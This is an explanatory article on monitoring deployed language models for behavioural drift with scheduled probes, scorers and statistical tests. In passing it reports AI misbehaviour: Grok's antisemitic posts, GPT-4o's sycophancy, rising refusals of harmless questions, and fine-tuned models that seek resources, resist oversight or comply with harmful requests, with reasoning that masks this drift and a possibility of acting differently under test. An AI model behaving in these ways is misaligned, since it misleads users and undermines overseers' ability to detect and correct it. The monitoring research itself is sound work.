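# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed language models with scheduled probes: thresholds, windows and probe intervals

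## Why deployed models change, and how a probe monitor works

Behavioural drift is a lasting change, sudden or gradual, in how a language model responds to the same prompts under the same settings. It mainly concerns people who use a model that someone else runs. They send text to an endpoint, the address where a provider serves a named model, and get text back, but they cannot see the weights, software or machines behind it. Health checks on an endpoint usually cover uptime, speed and errors, not the content of the replies. An endpoint can therefore pass these checks while refusing questions it used to answer, formatting its output differently or giving worse advice. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that such shifts can break programs that read a model's output, and that small variations early in a chain of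 automated steps can compound into large ones.

A probe monitor sends the same test prompts to the endpoint on a schedule, scores the replies, compares the scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough. Official guidance on this is limited. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reviewed the literature and held three workshops for its report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

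### Causes of drift

Some of the causes below are deliberate and some are accidents. Most of them leave the model's name untouched.

- New weights under an old name: the provider swaps in a new version and customers go on calling it as before. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, upgraded its V4.1 Flash model to a version labelled 1017, the name "deepseek-flash" simply began to lead to the new one.
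- Fine-tuning and other further training: the architecture stays the same and the behaviour moves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice and found a shift towards self-interested answers and compliance with harmful requests, neither of which is a medical matter.
- Quantisation: the provider stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, suspect that some providers do this quietly.
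- System prompts: these are the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives ahead of the user's message. Anyone with access can edit them in minutes.
- Sampling and reasoning settings: temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and an effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers.
- Inference software: a new engine, a new cache or a new kernel (the low-level code that does the arithmetic on the chip) can alter the probabilities from which the model draws its words.
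- Hardware and routing: providers spread requests over different machines and may divert some to a lighter model at busy times. In December 2025 the monitor that Leshin and colleagues run flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware provider after a machine failed.

The last two causes also produce variation that never settles. If a provider permanently splits its traffic between two kinds of chip, replies will differ from one request to the next even when nothing has changed. Leshin and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to distinguish a change from the normal variation of an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

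How often endpoints change is uncertain because providers seldom confirm it. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When the team wrote to some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The count is therefore based only on the statistical test.

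The behaviour of a single endpoint can also appear to change substantially. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares results for ChatGPT-5 through the same API from August and October 2025. In August the model displayed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours, such as sycophancy, as positive ones, and in October the ratio was reversed. However, the August figures came from an earlier benchmark's own run, so some of the difference may be due to how the two sets of tests were run.

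### Two cases from 2025

The companies have described two episodes in some detail. One involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users interacted with Grok while its system prompt was modified; xAI blamed two on employees and one on a bad update. In one of them, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced, someone changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

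In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler because an update to code upstream of the chatbot had brought old instructions back into use. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours, and engineers found the responsible lines by ablation, removing pieces of the instructions and testing again. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines it blamed in July was missing from the published history. Reading a provider's published prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing the system it deploys.

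The other case is an ordinary product update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new version of GPT-4o that the company rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

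OpenAI had tested this update before launch. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update. A scheduled monitor built from the same evaluations would presumably have missed the change too, however often it ran.

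### The monitoring loop

To see how the parts of a monitor work, suppose a pharmacy chain runs a website assistant on a hosted model and worries that the model will start refusing ordinary questions about over-the-counter medicines.

The chain writes 50 probes, which are fixed test prompts that the monitor sends to an endpoint on a schedule, such as a question about how long to wait between two doses of ibuprofen. Machine-learning researchers also use "probe" to mean a classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Kaplan notes that methods which read activations are sensitive but need access to the model's internals, which API customers lack.

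Every morning at six the monitor sends each probe four times under the same settings, and a script marks each of the 200 replies as a refusal or an answer. The percentage of refusals is that morning's reading. The probe interval is the time between rounds, here 24 hours.

For the first 14 days, the chain only records the readings. They average 6% and vary between 3% and 9% even though nothing has changed, because the model picks its words partly by chance. These 14 readings are the baseline, a record of a normal period with which the chain compares all later readings. The chain then sets a rule to raise an alarm if the average of the three most recent readings (the window) exceeds 10% (the threshold).

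At 6 p.m. on day 20, the provider edits its system prompt without notice, and the model starts responding more cautiously to questions about children. The readings on days 17 and 18 were 6% and 5%. The results of the next four rounds follow.

| Day | Reading | Average of last three | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 7% | 6.0% | no |
| 20 | 6% | 6.0% | no |
| 21 | 12% | 8.3% | no |
| 22 | 14% | 10.7% | yes |

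The alarm comes 36 hours after the change, and this interval is called the detection delay. If the chain had compared single readings with the same 10% threshold, the alarm would have come on day 21. But a single reading is noisier than an average of three, so chance variation would more often cause a false alarm, which is an alarm on an unchanged endpoint.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as change-point detection, the statistical problem of detecting a shift away from a baseline distribution quickly while keeping false alarms under control. If the change happens at time ν and the first alarm after it comes at time T, the detection delay is T − ν. If the endpoint never changes, every alarm is false, and the expected number of checks before the first one is the average run length. For a given set of probes and a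 given window, a higher threshold lengthens both the detection delay and the average run length, so either figure means little alone. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, an engineer's individual submission to the internet's standards body, Gaikwad (2026) likewise recommends that testers report speed and false alarms together, because lowering a detector's thresholds can make it arbitrarily fast.

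Smaller changes are also harder to detect. If the provider's edit had raised the true refusal rate from 6% to only 7%, the three-day average would have stayed under 10% on almost every morning, and the chain might not have learned of the change for months. A test's minimum detectable drift is the smallest change it finds with a stated probability, usually 80%, at a stated false-alarm rate.

After the alarm, the chain reads the replies and finds that nearly all the new refusals concern children's doses. It reruns the probes, checks that nobody has altered the scoring script or the settings, and asks the provider. Depending on the answer, it may rewrite its own instructions, send such questions to a pharmacist or move to another model. If it accepts the new behaviour, it records a new baseline so that the alarm doesn't sound every morning.

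Existing systems automate different parts of this loop. Leshin and colleagues' monitor adopts the most recent round as the new baseline as soon as it flags a change. This suits a log of when an endpoint changed, but the pharmacy chain would be unwise to copy it, because the unwanted refusals would become part of the baseline. *PRISM* (2026) describes a tool for business chatbots that reruns its whole test suite every day and treats the failure of any previously passing test as drift. The tool then drafts a repaired prompt for the operator to review. Reacting to individual failures is quick, but one unlucky reply can cause a false alarm unless each test repeats its prompt several times.

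### Probes and live traffic

An alternative is to monitor what real users ask and what the model answers. This needs no extra requests to the model and covers whatever users do, including things no test author thought of. However, the results can shift when users' questions change, even if the model stays the same. If the pharmacy chain tracked its live refusal rate, for example, the rate might rise every winter because more parents ask about children's coughs.

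Classical work on "concept drift" in machine learning studies how the inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, shift over time. In one experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model received a stream of data whose distribution drifted. The model's true risk passed the permitted level at step 280, and the proposed monitor raised its alarm at around step 500. An operator can use that alarm to learn that the service has become riskier, but it is not evidence that anyone altered the model.

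With fixed probes, a change in the readings cannot come from a change in what users ask. It can still come from chance or from the scorer, particularly if the scorer is a language model that its provider may update. Probes also generate their own requests, so the amount of data does not depend on user traffic. Gaikwad observes that a detector monitoring a rate in live traffic needs a certain number of requests to accumulate evidence, which takes longer at an endpoint with little traffic.

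Fixed probes detect only changes that affect the cases they test. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a system prompt line that capped reply length, and a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The API was unaffected, so probes of it would correctly have shown no change. Probes of Claude Code would have missed the bug unless one of them left a session idle for over an hour and then resumed it. Live user feedback did not quickly reveal the problem either, because Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

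### Two questions that need different probes

A monitor can check for changes in a behaviour that somebody cares about, or for any change at all in the served model. The pharmacy chain's probes do the first, as do Kaplan's, which cover willingness to accept human oversight, compliance with harmful requests and the pursuit of resources beyond what a task needs. Probes of this kind have to resemble the situations that matter, and somebody has to decide which replies count as bad. Kaplan also found that the drift he had induced was concentrated in particular behaviours, so a single score across all his probes would have missed it.

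The content of the prompt hardly matters if the goal is to detect any change at all. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or piece of a word), and compare the log probabilities that the endpoint reports for the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning or quantisation typically affects all of a model's weights, so it tends to change these log probabilities even for such a simple prompt. This method uses grey-box access, meaning output text plus token log probabilities. Leshin and colleagues use black-box access, which is output text only, so they need many more tokens per round.

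The two kinds of probe can give different results. An any-change monitor may raise an alarm over a new chip or a superficial edit to the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, even if users never notice a difference. Chauvin and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a model update, and they propose it as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation.

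Behaviour probes can also miss changes in a model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, on medical advice with a rising share of harmful content. Until that share exceeded three quarters, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, although its activations had shifted steadily. When he switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted too. This is one small model with deliberately induced drift, but the result matters for any monitor that runs its probes under a single reasoning setting. An operator who later shortens the reasoning to save money may trigger a change in behaviour that the probes never detected.

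## Probes that measure a named behaviour

A behaviour probe starts from a concern someone can state in a sentence, such as "the model might stop refusing harmful requests". To measure it, the operator has to choose the requests, define what counts as a refusal, pick a scorer and fix the settings the model runs under. The operator makes these choices before recording the baseline, because changing any of them later can shift the readings as much as a change in the model would.

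### From a concern to a reading

Kaplan starts with a question meant to bring out one tendency, for instance whether the model would accept its operator shutting it down. A language model rewrites the question in six ways, and Kaplan reviews each version before using it as a probe. Using several wordings guards against the first problem Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raise in a talk on evaluating language models, which is that a test result may come from the wording of the prompt and not from the model. If the model answers five wordings and refuses the sixth, an operator who sent only the sixth would record a refusal rate of 100%.

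A model tends to treat six wordings of one question alike, so Kaplan counts them as one independent unit in his statistics.

The next step is to list the possible kinds of reply and to decide which of them counts as the desired or "aligned" one. Kaplan's three sets of probes look like this:

| Behaviour | Questions | Kinds of reply | Aligned reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30, in six wordings each | seeks more resources or capability than the task needs; declines; hedges | declines |
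| Acceptance of oversight | 30, in six wordings each | accepts a stop or modification; accepts on conditions; refuses | accepts |
| Harmful requests | 35, in one wording each | refuses; complies | refuses |

The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a standard public benchmark, excluding its questions on chemical and biological weapons. Kaplan wrote the other questions himself and kept only those whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. If the right answer depended on who was in charge, the setting had to establish that person's authority, because a user can claim to be anyone. A chat question about something the model can't do in a chat, such as sending an email, had to ask what the model would do rather than ask it to act.

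Counting a hedge as not aligned is a judgement, and another operator might reasonably count it as aligned. That would change the rate, but the monitor could still detect a change over time as long as the rule stayed the same. The operator needs to set the rule before seeing the new replies, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that makes the change look large or small.

The reading for each behaviour is the share of aligned replies. Kaplan sends every probe twice, so a round on self-interest yields 360 replies, and if 342 are aligned, the reading is 95%. A reading that high varies little from round to round, which makes a small fall easier to detect. But it has almost no room to rise, so Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model's initial reading is away from both 0% and 100%.

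### What to hold constant

A reading depends on both the model and its settings. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example edits its system prompt, the refusal rate may change even though the provider has changed nothing. The chain can test the whole product by sending its probes with the same system prompt it uses for customers, but it then needs a new baseline after each edit. If it mainly wants to detect changes by the provider, it can instead give the probes a separate system prompt that it never edits.

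Temperature affects how steady the replies are. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's reaction to the same prompt flips between refusing and complying. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0, so even the lowest setting does not remove the variation. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of the prompts, a good reason to repeat probes. Temperature 0 gives the steadiest readings, but a test at 0 will miss some of the replies that a product running at 0.7 gives. Kaplan ran his probes at 0.7.

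The token limit matters most for models that reason before they answer, because they can use all their tokens on reasoning. Kaplan gave Qwen3.5-9B up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and asked again up to three times if no answer came. The original model almost never ran out. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the probes, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. A monitor that drops unanswered probes loses this evidence. Dropping them may also bias the remaining results. In a later experiment, the runs that Kaplan cut off mid-reasoning looked somewhat more drifted than those the model finished, though the intervals overlapped. It is better to count unanswered probes separately and keep the token limit and retry rule unchanged.

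The amount of reasoning can matter more than any of these settings, as Kaplan's main result below demonstrates.

### Keeping the scorer fixed

A script can recognise a refusal by its usual phrases, but open-ended replies often need a person or a language model to judge them. Kaplan uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to assign each reply to one of the categories. On a sample of 60 replies, this scorer agreed with reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position. The human check was limited, since Kaplan labelled only 20 of the 60 and an AI assistant labelled all of them. He also says the scorer comes from a different model family than the models under test, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama 3.1 8B, the other model he used.

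The scorer doesn't have to be perfect to detect drift. Suppose the true refusal rate is p, and the scorer labels a share s of the real refusals as refusals, along with a share f of the ordinary answers. The expected reading is then

sp + f(1 − p).

If the true rate moves from p to q while s and f stay the same, the reading moves by (s − f)(q − p). Constant errors therefore shrink a real change, but however large they are, they don't create a false one, because the difference is zero when q equals p. For example, the classifier Kaplan used for medical answers caught 77% of the answers known to be harmful (s = 0.77) and passed all of the correct ones (f = 0), so a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7 points.

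Kaplan concludes that a judge need not be more capable than the model it judges, provided that it treats replies from before and after the change in the same way. He makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots. The formula also requires s and f to stay the same for the new replies, but they may shift if the model adopts a style that the scorer scores less accurately.

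The cancellation fails if the scorer changes. Suppose the true refusal rate is 6%, and the pharmacy chain replaces its script with a hosted language model that at first makes no mistakes. After the provider updates the model, it misclassifies 5% of ordinary answers as refusals because they contain warnings. The measured refusal rate rises to 6% + 0.05 × 94%, or 10.7%, which is above the chain's 10% threshold even though the assistant has not changed.

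Such changes have happened without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied the Perspective API, a commercial service that many researchers use to score text for toxicity. They took a public set of about 100,000 prompts with scores from before September 2020 and scored the same text again in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored, unchanged replies of 37 language models on HELM, a benchmark that had been adding models for about six months. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 of the models, and 24 changed rank, including one OpenAI model that moved from 35th place to 23rd.

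Language-model judges can change in less predictable ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by giving a fixed pool of 348 research proposals to old and new versions of several judges. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, whereas GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the larger pool exactly the same score, although it wrote a specific rationale for each. A monitor using that judge would produce steady readings that were nearly useless for detecting drift.

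Zhang and Yang found that, for the Qwen and Gemma judges, a straight-line conversion from old scores to the new judge's scale accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. They suggest making about 200 test calls before a new judge takes over, to check first whether it still separates good items from bad, and then whether it ranks them in the same order. Correcting the average is enough only if both hold. They set the cut-offs for this check after seeing some of their data, so it needs more independent testing. The test items should also resemble the monitor's own replies, because the same Mistral judge had no such trouble with code reviews.

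Asking one judge several times and taking a vote does not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that such juries add little when the errors are correlated.

The simplest protection is to run an open-weight scorer with a fixed revision and prompt. A dated version of a hosted model is more stable than an undated name, but Zhang and Yang caution that it does not guarantee frozen weights. The scoring prompt should be fixed as carefully as the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told the same scorer to mark more strictly, and its average scores on a set of summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

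Li's solution is a set of anchors, fixed items with human ratings that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The anchors never pass through the monitored product, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores by at most about 0.07. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items of traffic, the method detected the swap in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items, it detected the swap in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries.

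A probe monitor can use its stored baseline replies as anchors. The pharmacy chain has 2,800 of these replies and could rescore a few hundred every week. If their labels change by more than the scorer's usual inconsistency, the scorer has changed. The chain should then rescore both the whole baseline and the recent replies before comparing them. This doesn't require human ratings, but without them the chain can't tell whether the new scorer is more or less accurate.

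### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A probe's results depend heavily on the choice of items and scorer, as the best-known attempt to measure changes in a hosted model shows. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many people took as proof that the model had become less intelligent.

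Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, though neither can do the task. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The models would list the divisors to check but not check them.

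For the final version, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on this set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, which is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The March version scored well above that, so it was not merely guessing on these items, and a real difference between the versions remained. The choice of composites may explain some of the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit.

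Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that a change in behaviour does not imply a loss of ability. In their account, a model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive for developers to repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes whether a given prompt brings those abilities out. The prompt in the prime-number test included an instruction to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version often did not follow this instruction and answered only yes or no.

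Another task in the final paper supports their reading. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. With a step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while without it accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, so the instruction had mostly stopped helping. The June version might still have been able to do the task with a different prompt, but neither test shows whether it could. Zou told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether the models are getting better or worse.

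The distinction may matter little to a business whose product relies on a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour can hurt users much as lost ability would. When a monitor reports that accuracy under a given prompt has fallen, the operator can try other prompts before concluding that the model can no longer do the task.

The code test has a similar history. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply unaltered to an online judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper had never checked whether the code itself was correct. The final version adds that check:

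| Replies that passed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, with the surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, exactly as returned | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, with the surrounding text removed | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's code had improved, but its formatting had become much worse for anyone feeding the output straight into a program. A single score can't show both changes, so a monitor should score format and substance separately. The operator needs a more tolerant parser when the format score triggers an alarm, and may need another model when the substance score does.

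Small formatting changes can cause large swings in measured accuracy. In another test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and the share of correct replies fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer.

The prime-number episode also shows that a set of probes should include items that call for opposite answers. To measure refusals, an operator needs both harmful requests that the model should refuse and ordinary ones that it should answer, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests alone. Between March and June, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. It had therefore become more reluctant in general, though the first result alone would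 look like an improvement in safety. Kaplan's 35 requests are all harmful, so they can detect a model that has become too compliant but not one that has started refusing harmless questions.

Even a balanced rate can stay the same while individual answers change. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the survey questions in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions were different in June. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, the answers differed on only 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. A monitor can detect these changes if it stores the answer to each probe.

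### Harmful training that reasoning concealed

Kaplan's medical-advice experiment tests how well behaviour probes detect drift of a known strength. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not reason before it answers. Each training set contained 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the sets differed only in the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice.

Kaplan compared each result with that of the same model trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning has side effects of its own. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 points after training on good medical advice, and Llama's fell by 19 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they suggest that a business could miss such changes if it tests a fine-tuned model only on the task it trained for.

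The minimum detectable drift was about 3 to 11 percentage points for self-interest, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, about 5 to 11 for oversight, and about 11 to 23 for harmful requests. The harmful-request set has few questions and no alternative wordings, so a monitor that used the same set would probably miss a 10-point fall in refusals. Better scoring would help little, because the scorer contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

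The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of aligned self-interest replies compared with the model trained on correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama on the two lower shares.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
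| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

In the 75% column, measured self-interest drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), so the probes detected nothing. With reasoning off, it drifted by 30.4 points in the same model. The model also differed on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, offering harmful advice on 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

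A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. Kaplan measured 21 points of drift in the 75% model with no reasoning and about 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, even though this budget cut the model off before it finished reasoning in 87% of the runs. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the effect was smaller and less certain than that of real reasoning.

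The cause is still unclear. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's earlier safety training. It also pushes every version of the model's score towards the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see, but Kaplan points out that this could not hide a 30-point difference. He found little sign that the model was planning misconduct and hiding it, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in under 2% of cases.

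A monitor should run two series of probes, one with the reasoning setting that customers use and one with reasoning off or as low as the endpoint allows. Each series needs its own baseline.

### Why one overall score is not enough

Before the main experiment, Kaplan ran a broader set of 47 questions covering seven behaviours, including sycophancy and honesty about mistakes, to compare the Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice with the original model. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so a monitor that tracked only the overall score would have detected no change. But the aligned rate fell by about 18 points on the self-interest questions and about 16 points on the oversight questions, although the oversight result was borderline.

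Averaging explains this. If all seven behaviours had equal weight and the other five had not changed, falls of 18 and 16 points would have lowered the average by about 5, which is still within the noise of that run. Improvements in the other behaviours would have made the fall in the average even smaller. Separate rates avoid this dilution, but each depends on fewer questions and so is noisier, and having several rates makes a false alarm more likely. Kaplan dealt with this by writing new questions for the two behaviours that had moved and testing again. Self-interest then fell by 12 points relative to the model trained on correct advice, with an interval from 8 to 17. He had expected a smaller fall than in the first test, because he had picked the behaviour for its large initial effect.

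How far these results apply to commercial endpoints is uncertain. Kaplan used small models and deliberately induced drift, and tested no closed models or provider updates. Such updates might move other behaviours or conceal less. Most of the harmful shares were tested with a single training run. Readings of the unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, which affects the reasoning-on figures in particular, though the gap at 75% is ten times as large. A second topic, risky financial advice, moved self-interest by 41 points on Llama but by only 6 on Qwen with reasoning on, and the Qwen effect was indistinguishable from noise once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. The probes also look like tests, and a model that recognised them could behave differently with real users.

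## Probes that detect any change in the served model

The pharmacy chain's probes are questions about medicines, so they could miss a change that affects other subjects. An any-change monitor checks whether an endpoint's replies still follow the same probability distribution as before, whatever their subject, so it needs no scorer.

### Why a prompt without content works

For each position in a reply, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the model draws that token with probability

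P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A new system prompt can affect any reply. Fine-tuning can too, even on an unrelated subject, because each logit depends on weights throughout the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data (42 optimisation steps), their test distinguished the new model's continuations from the original's more than half of the time.

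Some changes escape these probes. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the end-of-text token more likely, which might not affect the first token of a reply. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. A filter that reacts only to certain topics would also not change the reply to an empty prompt.

Detecting any change in the served model is what statisticians call a two-sample problem. The monitor has one sample of replies from the baseline distribution P and another from the current distribution Q, and tests the hypothesis that P = Q. The operator fixes the false-alarm rate, often at 5%. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when P and Q differ.

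Samples of replies are hard to compare because so many replies are possible. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so two samples of 50-token replies may have no reply in common even if they come from the same model. The methods below either take partial similarity between replies into account or compare only the first token.

### Model Equality Testing: comparing whole replies

Gao and colleagues' test uses 25 prompts, each containing a 100-character Wikipedia extract in one of five languages and an instruction to continue the paragraph. It samples about ten continuations per prompt from each of the two models being compared, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens.

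It then measures how similar the replies are. The Hamming kernel, a simple measure of similarity, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. From these counts the test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the baseline sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

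Suppose the baseline replies to one prompt are "the bank was founded" and "the bank was opened", and the new replies are "the firm was founded" and "a firm was founded". If each word is one token, the two baseline replies match each other in three positions, and so do the two new replies. The four pairs of one baseline reply and one new reply match in 3, 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 2. The MMD is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. If both samples came from the same model, the expected value would be zero.

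The MMD can be positive by chance, so a permutation test checks whether the observed value is unusually large. The test pools the replies, shuffles them, splits them into two artificial samples and recomputes the MMD. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave an MMD at least as large as the observed one. A p-value below 5% triggers an alarm.

A test that counted only identical replies would find few matches in samples this small. The Hamming kernel avoids that problem, but it compares only how often each token appears at each position. Two models could therefore combine tokens differently and still have an MMD of zero.

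In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected all complete model swaps except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

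Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and got less favourable results. Its power against quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which was also the false-alarm rate, so the test usually did little better than chance. They also found that the MMD between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider. This is a particular problem for someone comparing a provider's model with their own copy. A constant difference between machines matters less in drift monitoring, which compares an endpoint with its own past.

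### Logprob tracking: measuring the probabilities directly

A sampled token reveals only which option the model happened to draw, whereas log probabilities contain much more information. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob tracking works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Depending on the provider, the list covers the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. Repeat this N times for the baseline and N times for the current endpoint. The benchmark below uses N = 10.
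3. Collect every token that appears in any list. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list, because its true log probability cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over the baseline replies and over the new replies.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.

If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

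S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

An invented example with three tokens gives these values:

| Token | Baseline average | New average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| "It" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "The" | −2.90 | −2.93 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.24, so S = 0.24/3 = 0.08. To check whether 0.08 is large, the test shuffles the 20 replies between the two groups many times and recomputes S after each shuffle, as in Model Equality Testing. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

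The log probabilities vary between requests even when the endpoint is unchanged. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around its average. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever two lists of log probabilities differed would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

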